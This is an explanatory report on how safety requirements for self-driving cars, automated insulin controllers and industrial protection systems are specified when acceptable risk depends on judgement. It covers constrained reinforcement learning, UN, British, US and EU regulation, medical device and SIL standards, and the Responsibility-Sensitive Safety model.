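# Defining safety requirements for autonomous vehicles, medical devices and industrial control when safety is partly a matter of judgement

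## What a safety requirement is and where judgement enters

A safety requirement specifies what a system must do or avoid so that the risk it creates stays acceptable. Engineers write such requirements for self-driving cars, insulin pumps that set their own dose and the control systems of chemical plants. A machine cannot use most of them as written. A steering computer cannot apply "Leave cyclists enough room" until someone chooses a quantity that sensors can measure and sets a limit on it. A requirement written as a limit on a measurable quantity is a constraint, and it is valid if obeying it keeps the real risk at the level its makers intended.

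Several steps lie between the words and the number, and at each of them somebody makes a choice that measurement alone does not settle.

### From harm to a number

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, provides the common vocabulary. It defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

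Even the definition of harm is unsettled. Existing automotive safety standards define harm as physical injury only, according to *Risk Management Core* (2023), which attempts to merge the terms of several standards. By that definition, a close pass that frightens a cyclist without injuring them does no harm. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) define harm more broadly, as damage to anything that the people affected value, including mobility and lawfulness.

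They also show how a hazard turns into harm. Wherever cars drive, a car might hit a pedestrian, but the hazard stays latent until a car behaves wrongly near one, for example by failing to slow. If nobody can then avert the collision, the pedestrian is injured. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the car misbehaves, how much time it spends near pedestrians and how often someone can still avert a collision. Judgement enters in deciding which causes of misbehaviour to list. Broken electronics are an obvious cause, but it is easier to overlook a situation the designers never considered, in which a car can misbehave even though all its parts work.

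Setting the tolerable level of risk leaves the most room for judgement. ISO/IEC list what may determine it: society's values, a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, its suitability and its cost. They give no formula for combining these, and they want the level reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes further reduction affordable. Other glossaries are no more specific. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reproduces one that ties unreasonable risk to "valid societal moral concepts", and the IEC entry on safety in electrical energy storage has a note that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". The law offers benchmarks, such as the careful and competent human driver, but somebody must still turn them into figures.

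Outside engineering, people often take "safe" to mean free of all risk. Nolte and colleagues warn that a regulation based on that meaning could leave developers in legal doubt or keep automated vehicles off the road, because a car cautious enough to remove every risk would be of little use as transport.

When a car overtakes a cyclist, the potential harm is a knock or a fall, and the requirement is to pass without creating an intolerable risk of either. British engineers might look for the constraint in The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, the official rules and advice for road users. Rule 163 advises leaving at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph and "more space" above that, without giving a figure. Cycling UK's *Why we need minimum safe overtaking distances in the Highway Code* had welcomed a draft that specified 2 metres above 30 mph, and 2 metres for large vehicles in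 all conditions, but Rule 163 contains neither figure for cyclists.

A human driver can follow advice to leave "more" room at higher speeds, but a controller needs a function that gives the clearance for each speed. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) sets the required clearance in simulated driving to d₀ + hv, where v is the car's speed and the designer chooses d₀ and h. If engineers used that form for cyclists and fitted it to 1.5 metres at 30 mph and 2 metres at 60 mph, it would require only about 1.33 metres at 20 mph, which is less than the Code advises. They could add a floor of 1.5 metres, add a sudden step at 30 mph or use a different curve, but the Code does not help them choose.

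A safety requirement for an automatic insulin controller has to balance two harms. Too little glucose in the blood can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness within hours, while too much damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. The usual target for most adults with diabetes is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. Lowering glucose from the top of that range makes a dangerous low more likely, so the limits implicitly reflect a judgement about how much risk of a seizure tonight is acceptable to reduce the risk of kidney disease in twenty years. The controller's sensor usually measures glucose in the fluid under the skin rather than in the blood, and its readings lag behind blood glucose by some minutes.

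The temperature limit of a pressure vessel also involves judgement, although it depends more obviously on physics. Steel weakens as it gets hot, and the wall must stay below the temperature at which it can no longer hold the pressure. The margin below that temperature depends on how unlikely a burst has to be, and it must allow for the hottest spot, which may not be where the thermometer is. If the contents react and give off heat, the limit may have to be much lower, below the point at which the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

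In all three cases a controller can obey its constraint and still do harm. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), the record of a German-led project on auditing such systems, gives the example of mobile robots in open work yards. These robots move among cyclists and other moving objects, and the behaviour that engineers specified may be unsafe in a situation they did not foresee.

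### Safe sets, costs and thresholds

One way to set a controller's limits is to define a safe set, which contains all the states of the system that count as safe. For the vessel, this could be every combination of temperature and pressure that the wall can bear. In the IEC entry, an energy store is in a safe state only if no conditions that might lead to intolerable risk can occur. A car sliding on ice towards a cyclist two metres away fails that test, even though it hasn't touched anyone. A useful safe set for a car therefore has to include speed and direction as well as position.

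In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers often define safety with a cost function, which scores how unsafe each step is, rather than with a set of unsafe states. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the cost can be based on such a set, either as a yes-or-no signal for being in it or as a quantity that varies with the distance to its boundary.

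The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each time t the system is in a state sₜ and the controller takes an action aₜ. It then receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and a cost c(sₜ, aₜ), and the system moves to a new state with some probability. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write the task as finding the policy that will

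maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E is the expected value, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the threshold, the total cost allowed.

The controller can learn how the world responds to its actions by trying them, but it cannot learn this way what ought to count as a cost (c) or how much cost is too much (d). Someone outside the model has to supply both, and "safe" is then defined by what they supplied. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), for example, a policy counts as safe if its expected cost is below d. Li and colleagues regard real safety constraints as often subjective and hard to specify, and try to infer c and d from people's comparisons, which moves the judgement to the people doing the comparing.

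A made-up insulin controller shows why these two choices matter. Suppose the cost is 1 for each five-minute reading below 70 and 0 otherwise, each day is one run, the discount is ignored, and d is 12, so the patient may spend an average of one hour a day below 70. A reading of 69 then has the same cost as a reading of 40, which doctors would not accept. Worse, a controller that leaves the patient slightly low for an hour every day has the same expected cost as one that causes no lows on nine days and ten hours of them on the tenth, so both satisfy the constraint.

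That is a property of averages, and other kinds of limit behave differently. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common forms. For a reader new to the field, the most important distinction is between limits that hold at every step, on average, and with a stated probability.

A limit at every step requires the cost to stay at or below its threshold at each moment, with probability 1. The vessel's maximum temperature is naturally of this kind. The threshold may change with time, as a speed limit does along a road. (A weaker version bounds only the *expected* cost at each step, so "at every step" in a paper's description does not always mean "never exceeded".)

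The limit in the CMDP above applies only to the average. This suits harms that add up but are minor individually, such as wear, but is poorly suited to totals that must never exceed a fixed amount. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before it reaches a charger must be less than its battery holds. If the designers limit only the average over many trips, the battery can run flat on some of them, so the limit must apply to every trip.

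A limit with a stated probability, or chance constraint, caps the probability that the system enters an unsafe state at any time during a run, for instance at one trip in a hundred. Wachi and colleagues call this form quite challenging to solve directly, and researchers often use an inequality instead: the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number per trip at or below 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most one trip in a hundred has an unsafe step. A system can still meet the chance constraint when the expected number is much higher. If one trip in a hundred is unsafe and contains a hundred unsafe steps, the expected number is 1. A chance constraint does not account for how long a violation lasts, which matters a great deal for a patient with low glucose.

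### Why a valid constraint may be missing

The mathematics assumes that a suitable c and d exist and that somebody can write them down. This may be untrue for four separate reasons.

People may agree on how large a risk is and disagree about whether it is acceptable. Suppose researchers had measured exactly how a cyclist's risk of injury falls as drivers leave a wider gap when overtaking. A cyclist who rides to work every day and a driver stuck behind her could both accept the measurements but want different gaps, because a wider one means a longer wait for the driver. The Highway Code puts the cyclist's safety ahead of the driver's wait, since it tells drivers to hold back if they cannot give the recommended clearance.

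The point where harm begins may be unknown. The effects of low blood glucose, for example, do not start abruptly at 70 mg/dL. Some people feel ill above that level, while others notice nothing well below it because repeated lows have dulled their warning signs. A single threshold for everyone is a convention, since the change is gradual and varies from person to person.

The idea behind a safety requirement may be hard to express in measurable terms. For *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) worked with Siemens engineers on a device that detects cooling faults in electric motors. Its main requirement was to raise an alarm "when the cooling system is abnormal". In three workshops, the group mapped how a fault affects temperature, magnetic flux and vibration, and derived five further requirements. One is that the device must not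 diagnose a cooling fault from vibration alone, because a damaged fan can shake the motor without stopping the cooling. This was progress, but none of the five gives a value at which cooling becomes abnormal.

Finally, there may be too little data to confirm a limit, even one that everyone understands and accepts. Suppose a temperature limit is meant to keep the chance of a burst below one in 100,000 per vessel per year. Even with no bursts, it would take about 300,000 vessel-years of operation to show this with 95 per cent confidence, and the vessels would have to be alike and run in the same way. Few operators could collect such a record, and designs change in the meantime.

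More data can resolve uncertainty about facts but not disagreement about values. The point at which harm begins and the burst rate are both factual matters, though the burst rate may take longer to establish than anyone can wait. Research on cyclists also has many factual disputes. *A Sensor-Based and GIS-Linked Analysis of Road Characteristics Influencing Lateral Passing Distance* cites one study in which drivers left cyclists about 4 centimetres more room for every extra 10 centimetres of road width, a Swedish study that found no significant link between passing distance and lane width, and another in which lane width mattered only at speed limits above 30 mph. Better measurements on more roads could settle these disputes, but not the question of how long a driver ought to wait.

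In practice the two kinds of dispute are mixed together. Someone who asks for 2 metres may care more about cyclists than someone content with 1.5, or may believe that the draught from a lorry is more dangerous. It helps to ask whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted all the same probabilities. "Abnormal cooling" doesn't fit neatly into either kind, because data on the motor won't help until somebody decides what "abnormal" covers, and that decision depends partly on how many false alarms the plant's operators will tolerate.

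### What changes when a component learns

Engineers routinely write safety specifications for conventional automatic controllers, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) acknowledges, but the task becomes harder as the setting grows more open-ended. Learned components tend to be used in the harder settings, and engineers choose machine learning for perception largely because they cannot write the rules down. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with the task of specifying how to recognise a pedestrian. Rules only partly capture such a category, and people need examples as well. Yet ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in car electronics, assumes that engineers have specified each component completely and can check it against the specification. A set of training pictures cannot serve as that specification because it contains a finite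 number of cases, whereas a specification covers every case of a given kind, including those that nobody has photographed.

The problem extends beyond perception. *Safe AI* (2022) describes a "semantic gap" between the function people intend and the function they specify, and attributes it partly to handing over decisions that people used to make by intuition or ethical judgement. A driver who edges past a child wobbling on a bicycle makes such a decision, usually without noticing. Developers generally close such gaps one at a time as they find them, for example by adding a siren detector. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), each addition makes the vehicle more complex, and there are always more rare situations to handle.

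Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose using large AI models to draft requirements from regulations, incident reports and expert knowledge, and having people and checking tools test the drafts. They caution that "maintain a safe distance" becomes precise only when someone spells out the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the surroundings, and that a well-formed formula can still misstate the original requirement or drop an important exception.

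Even a good limit depends on the machine-learned components around it. A car's planning software applies the 1.5-metre rule only to the cyclists that its perception software detects, so if the perception software misses a cyclist, the planner can satisfy the rule in every calculation and still drive into him. In 2022, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* put the likelihood of error in common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers had applied many of the usual precautions. These figures have probably improved since.

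## What laws and standards demand, and what they leave open

Before a self-driving car, an insulin controller or a plant's emergency shutdown system goes into service, someone has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Laws and standards specify who makes that decision and what evidence they need, but rarely how much risk is too much. Any figures they give usually apply to things engineers can measure repeatedly, such as the accuracy of a glucose sensor or how often a valve fails to close.

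### International rules for automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree common vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as Britain and EU members. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 sets similar requirements under a separate agreement, whose parties include the United States.

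Neither text bound anyone on the day of the vote. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to No. 185. It will enter into force unless more than a fifth of them do. The global technical regulation works differently. Each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of it, and can give notice that it is unable to, as the US regulator explained in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.)

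Under both texts a manufacturer must run a safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and keep monitoring them after sale. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, found general requirements in the draft, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative ones. The omission was deliberate. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations Regulation* (2026).

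The texts require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they leave open how good that driver is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed passage for the official guidance, which treats the driver as a "general concept" and calls for each manufacturer to explain how it determines and applies that concept. A manufacturer may compare its system with a model of a reference driver, show that the system behaves as such a driver would, or do both, and the guidance does not favour any of these approaches. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the same clause with different drivers in mind, and the approval authority would have to decide whether each choice was sound.

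Industry and consumer groups both objected to this when NHTSA asked for comments. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, complained that the draft doesn't define the baseline or explain how to demonstrate equivalence to it. Consumer Reports (2026) called the comparison with a hypothetical driver a foundational concept, but insufficient without objective criteria.

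Consumer Reports wants independent experts or the regulator to assess every safety case, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its car is safe enough. The Alliance doubts that outside review helps, since a reviewer's verdict is also subjective, and prefers measurable tests in defined scenarios. It still supported adopting the text.

The Alliance considers another clause, the ban on causing collisions, unachievable because dirt can cover a sensor, other road users do unexpected things and a car needs distance to stop. It would replace the ban with a duty to avoid unreasonable risk. That would be fairer to a manufacturer whose car could not avoid a collision, but the new rule would be less strict and no easier to measure than the careful driver standard.

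Even counting the failures requires definitions. The draft makes an injury reportable if it needs "medical attention", which the Alliance thinks could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It also makes a crash reportable if a vehicle has to be towed away, but a gentle bump can immobilise an automated car by slightly damaging a sensor. Manufacturers and regulators would have to agree on such thresholds before they could compare fleets' records.

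Another dispute was about who or what the rules protect. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some of the experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

The drafters have continued to find gaps. For a meeting in October 2026, Britain listed requirements in No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decision or find the cause of a crash. Japan proposed identifying the issues before considering amendments. China has drafted a national rule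 based on the global text, with more detailed provisions, according to its representative in the session records of GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Britain's careful driver and the refusal of a numerical target

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 counts a vehicle as travelling safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". The Act leaves the meaning of "acceptably" to a Statement of Safety Principles, which the Secretary of State for Transport must write and then take into account when authorising vehicles. The statement must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

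This choice of benchmark followed years of disagreement. The Law Commissions, which review the law of England and Wales and of Scotland, consulted on three standards. A vehicle could be

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver,
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or
- safer overall than the average human driver.

The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car could beat the average and still drive worse than an attentive person. An overall comparison also lets gains for some people offset losses for others, so total injuries could fall while cyclists became worse off. The fault standard removes the first problem, but a car could meet it without trying to avoid crashes that other people cause.

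According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026), all the respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. Without a consensus on the standard, the Commissions recommended in 2022 that the Secretary of State, who answers to Parliament, should set it. When the government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56 per cent of respondents to its consultation were in favour and 39 per cent against. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, while others feared that the vehicles could not meet this one.

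The Department published its draft statement in June 2026 and kept the careful and competent driver as the minimum. It rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined or measured one. The same objection applies to the standard it chose, since the Department acknowledges that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. Participants in the public workshops it commissioned also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. Its stronger reasons were that a higher British standard would depart from the UN rules and could delay vehicles that would save lives.

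In place of a definition, the draft has ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
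9. drive themselves only within their design limits;
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

An engineer who tries to turn these principles into constraints soon meets the difficulties described in the previous section. The first principle brings in the Highway Code, including its advice to give cyclists "more space" above 30 mph. The sixth includes avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so somebody has to choose the groups, measure each one's present risk and decide what counts as disproportionate. The tenth is more helpful. If a manufacturer compares its vehicle with human drivers, those drivers should be representative of British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. This comes closer than anything else in the draft to defining the careful driver, but it doesn't specify a reaction time or crash rate.

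Some people had asked for a numerical standard, such as requiring vehicles to cause a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to be as safe as a given top percentage of drivers. The Department refused for several reasons. Showing that a vehicle meets such a standard would take large amounts of data, and no self-driving vehicles yet operate at scale in Britain. A fair benchmark is hard to find, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. The Department also feared setting a standard too high for anyone to meet. Finally, the Secretary of State must authorise a vehicle before it has a record on British roads, so collision statistics would arrive too late to inform that decision.

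According to the preamble of a 2022 EU rule on approving fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, complex systems call for documents from the manufacturer as well as tests to demonstrate freedom from unreasonable safety risks. An annex gives an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Even if nobody died, it would take about 30 million hours to show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet met the indicative criterion, or almost three and a half years for a thousand cars driving day and night.

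Larger fleets will eventually supply the data, but the data will not determine which benchmark to use. For now, the Department infers that if each vehicle shows the behaviours of careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. That is plausible, but a vehicle could show every listed behaviour during its assessment and still crash too often in situations the assessors did not test. The Act's two aims concern results on the road, which only the annual monitoring it requires can check.

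The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering whether to compare automated lane-keeping systems with a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Such drivers exist, so researchers could study them, even if the examiners who admit them to the programme still use judgement.

British industry largely supports the draft. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a transport technology association, calls it a sensible foundation. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports using behaviours rather than numerical targets but asks for more guidance on how assessors will apply them. Lawyers mainly criticise the draft's weak wording. Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, want it to require vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk rather than only "seek to" do so, and they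 consider "being considerate" around vulnerable people a weaker standard than that of a careful driver.

The statement was not final when techUK published its reply in autumn 2026. The Department still had to analyse the responses, and the finished text needs Parliament's approval. The government's consultation on the wider rules for authorising and monitoring vehicles was due around the turn of the year.

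### The American plan for repeatable tests

American law makes it difficult to adopt a standard like Britain's. Federal vehicle safety standards must be objective, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need to know whether they comply. NHTSA investigates defects and orders recalls afterwards. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

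*US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (Stillman, Bloomberg, July 2026) reports that NHTSA intends to write requirements for how automated vehicles behave, after incidents involving school buses and construction zones. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets them. The plan's entry in the federal regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget describes a list of "behavioral competencies" and tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable.

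These tests do not exist yet. NHTSA will first ask the public how to assess performance, and officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards. Meanwhile, it is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments on the update until 31 July 2027. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, a truckers' group, asked for rigorous oversight instead of "unverified assurances from industry", as Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reported.

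A repeatable test would remove some judgement from the decision about each vehicle. Suppose a car passes if it stops at least six metres short of a stopped school bus with flashing lights. Two testers would reach the same verdict, but whoever wrote the test would already have used judgement to choose the bus, the six metres and the number of failures allowed in a hundred attempts. The test would also not show how the car responds to a bus half hidden by a lorry, and a developer could train its software on the published scenarios. A safety case can cover situations outside any test, but whether it is accepted depends on who reviews it.

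### Medical devices

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires manufacturers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable levels.

A medical device manufacturer's top management defines a policy for setting criteria for acceptable risk. The policy must take account of regulations, the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected. The manufacturer then writes the criteria into a plan, including some for harms whose probability nobody can estimate. For each hazardous situation, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, compares the result with the criteria and reduces the risk where necessary. It then evaluates the remaining risk, both for each hazard and for the device as a whole. If a risk is still too high by the manufacturer's own criteria and cannot practicably be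 reduced, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefits.

Two manufacturers of insulin controllers could both follow this procedure, one accepting a severe low once in 100 years of a patient's use and the other once in 1,000. The standard does not specify which is right. The choice also depends on the benefits, because people with diabetes have severe lows without a controller too. A device that causes a few and prevents many more may be well worth having, even though it harms some patients. The EU's medical device law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk.

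In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence for medical devices like these before they are sold. Its guidance on physiologic closed-loop control, final since September 2023, covers devices that adjust treatment automatically from measurements of the patient. It recommends that manufacturers explain how the controller works, what could go wrong and what the device falls back on when sensor data are missing or wrong. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers provide evidence on the data behind a model and its performance in different groups of patients, along with plans to monitor it in use. Under a companion guidance, final since December 2024, a manufacturer can obtain advance approval for planned changes to its AI if it sets out how it will test them and what results it will accept. None of the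 three documents binds manufacturers or sets a general limit on harm.

The FDA sets precise accuracy limits for continuous glucose monitors that work with automatic insulin controllers. For example, when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, more than 85 per cent of its readings must be within 15 mg/dL of the true blood value, and the manufacturer has to show this with 95 per cent confidence. The sensor must never read below 70 mg/dL when the blood value is above 180 mg/dL. The regulation for the controller, which calculates how much insulin to give, instead requires clinical performance that the FDA determines to be appropriate.

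The FDA can check a glucose sensor's readings against a laboratory measurement of blood taken at the same moment. It has no equivalent test for the right balance between the risk of low blood glucose tonight and the risk of kidney disease in twenty years. Even the sensor's accuracy limits depend on judgement, since somebody had to decide that 85 per cent was enough.

### Industrial protection and the price of a stricter target

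Industrial standards appear the most mathematical of all. IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to chemical plants and other process industries. They grade protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency valve, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed:

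| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every ten years, and the vessel bursts if a valve then fails to relieve it. The plant's owner will tolerate 5 bursts in 10,000 years of operation. The frequency of bursts is the frequency of demands multiplied by the probability of failure, so the most the owner can allow is

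0.0005 per year ÷ 0.1 per year = 0.005.

The valve is allowed to fail on one demand in 200, which is SIL 2. If the owner makes the target ten times stricter, the valve is allowed to fail on only one demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. The requirement is also SIL 3 if the target stays the same but dangerous pressure turns out to occur every year.

The target affects what engineers must build. Suppose a single valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and staff test it annually. A fault will then go unnoticed for about half a year on average, so the valve's average probability of failure is about 0.01 × ½ = 0.005, which meets the first target. Testing the valve roughly every five weeks would reduce this to 0.0005, but for SIL 3 the process standard normally also requires a second device that can take over if the first fails.

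The arithmetic is exact, but the standards do not set the tolerable frequency. IEC 61511 defines tolerable risk in terms of society's current values, much as the ISO/IEC guide does, and owners usually take their targets from company tables.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggested that workers should normally face a yearly risk of death of no more than 1 in 1,000, and members of the public who have a risk imposed on them no more than 1 in 10,000. It regards a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the owner must take every further precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That test goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner's death.

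HSE's figures leave the choice between the two valves open. Suppose a particular operator is often elsewhere on the site, so that only one burst in six would kill her. Her risk of death from this hazard is about 1 in 12,000 a year under the first target and about 1 in 120,000 under the stricter one. Both lie between the limits for workers, though HSE would also count her risk from other hazards towards her total.

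The decision therefore depends on cost. The stricter target would prevent about 0.0015 deaths over twenty years, counting only this operator. If the owner values preventing a death at £2 million, roughly the figure British government departments use, the benefit is worth £3,000. Suppose the second valve costs £20,000. An owner who considers a cost grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit would not buy it, while one who sets the threshold at ten times would have to. HSE has no formula for choosing the multiple, although it expects a larger one where the risk is higher. Two careful engineers could therefore arrive at different safety levels for the same plant, even with the same failure data and under the same law.

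### The EU's general rules for AI and machinery

The EU AI Act applies the same duty to many kinds of high-risk system. Under Article 9, the provider must identify and reduce risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable" or state who does the judging. In practice the provider judges first, because the duty falls on it, and for some types of system an outside body checks its work. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but does not set their values.

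These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as safety components in electricity and gas supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Article 9 will not apply directly to cars, but the European Commission has to take its requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules.

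The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to giving engineers a requirement they can build to. Manufacturers must assess and reduce risks, again without a numerical limit on what remains. But if a machine learns or acts with some autonomy, its control system must not take it beyond its defined task and movement space. The builder of a factory robot can draw that limit as a boundary on a floor plan. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

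### Who decides

| Field | Who accepts the remaining risk | What the rules leave undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles under UN Regulation No. 185 | The manufacturer argues its case and an approval authority agrees or refuses | How well a competent and careful driver drives; what is "unreasonable" |
| Vehicles in Britain | The Secretary of State | What careful driving means in figures; when a group's extra risk is disproportionate |
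| Vehicles in the United States | The manufacturer, subject to later investigation | Which behaviours to test and the pass marks |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer, with a regulator or approved body reviewing the evidence | How much harm a given benefit justifies |
| Process plants in Britain | The owner, who answers to HSE | The target between the outer limits; "grossly disproportionate" |
| High-risk AI in the EU | The provider, sometimes with an outside assessor | What is "acceptable" |

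Manufacturers or owners make the first judgement in nearly every row, and they have an interest in the answer. This is partly unavoidable because they know the system best, but it makes independent review important. Arrangements for that review differ more than the wording of the standards does. An American carmaker can sell a vehicle that meets existing standards without prior approval, whereas the maker of a new insulin controller must satisfy the FDA first.

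Open wording is also useful because a word such as "unreasonable" can become more demanding as technology improves, whereas a fixed figure can become outdated. The UN drafters also had to cover everything from motorway driving to city robotaxis. But the engineer must choose a number today without knowing whether others will accept it. That number may be examined twice, because, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out, a manufacturer has to justify its argument before release and again in any liability case. The court in such a case knows which accident happened, which the engineer could not have known when weighing all the possible ones.

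## Formal models of safe driving and the numbers they need

A law that requires manufacturers to match a careful and competent driver gives their engineers no figures. Since about 2017, several groups have tried to supply some by writing driving rules as formulas or in formal logic. A formula gives an exact answer for any speed and distance, and engineers can prove theorems about it. But somebody has to choose values for some of the quantities in it, such as how hard the car in front might brake.

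### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed the best-known of these models, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They doubted that test driving could show a car to be safe enough. They put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and assumed that society would want a machine to be a thousand times safer. Showing that would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They wanted instead to have rules from which they could prove that a car never causes a crash.

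No rule can keep a car out of every crash, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbour swerves into it. RSS instead interprets the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. It does so through five "common sense" rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as given rather than taken, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

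d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the following car and u the speed of the car in front. The response time ρ is how long the following car takes to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate in that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at B or less. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

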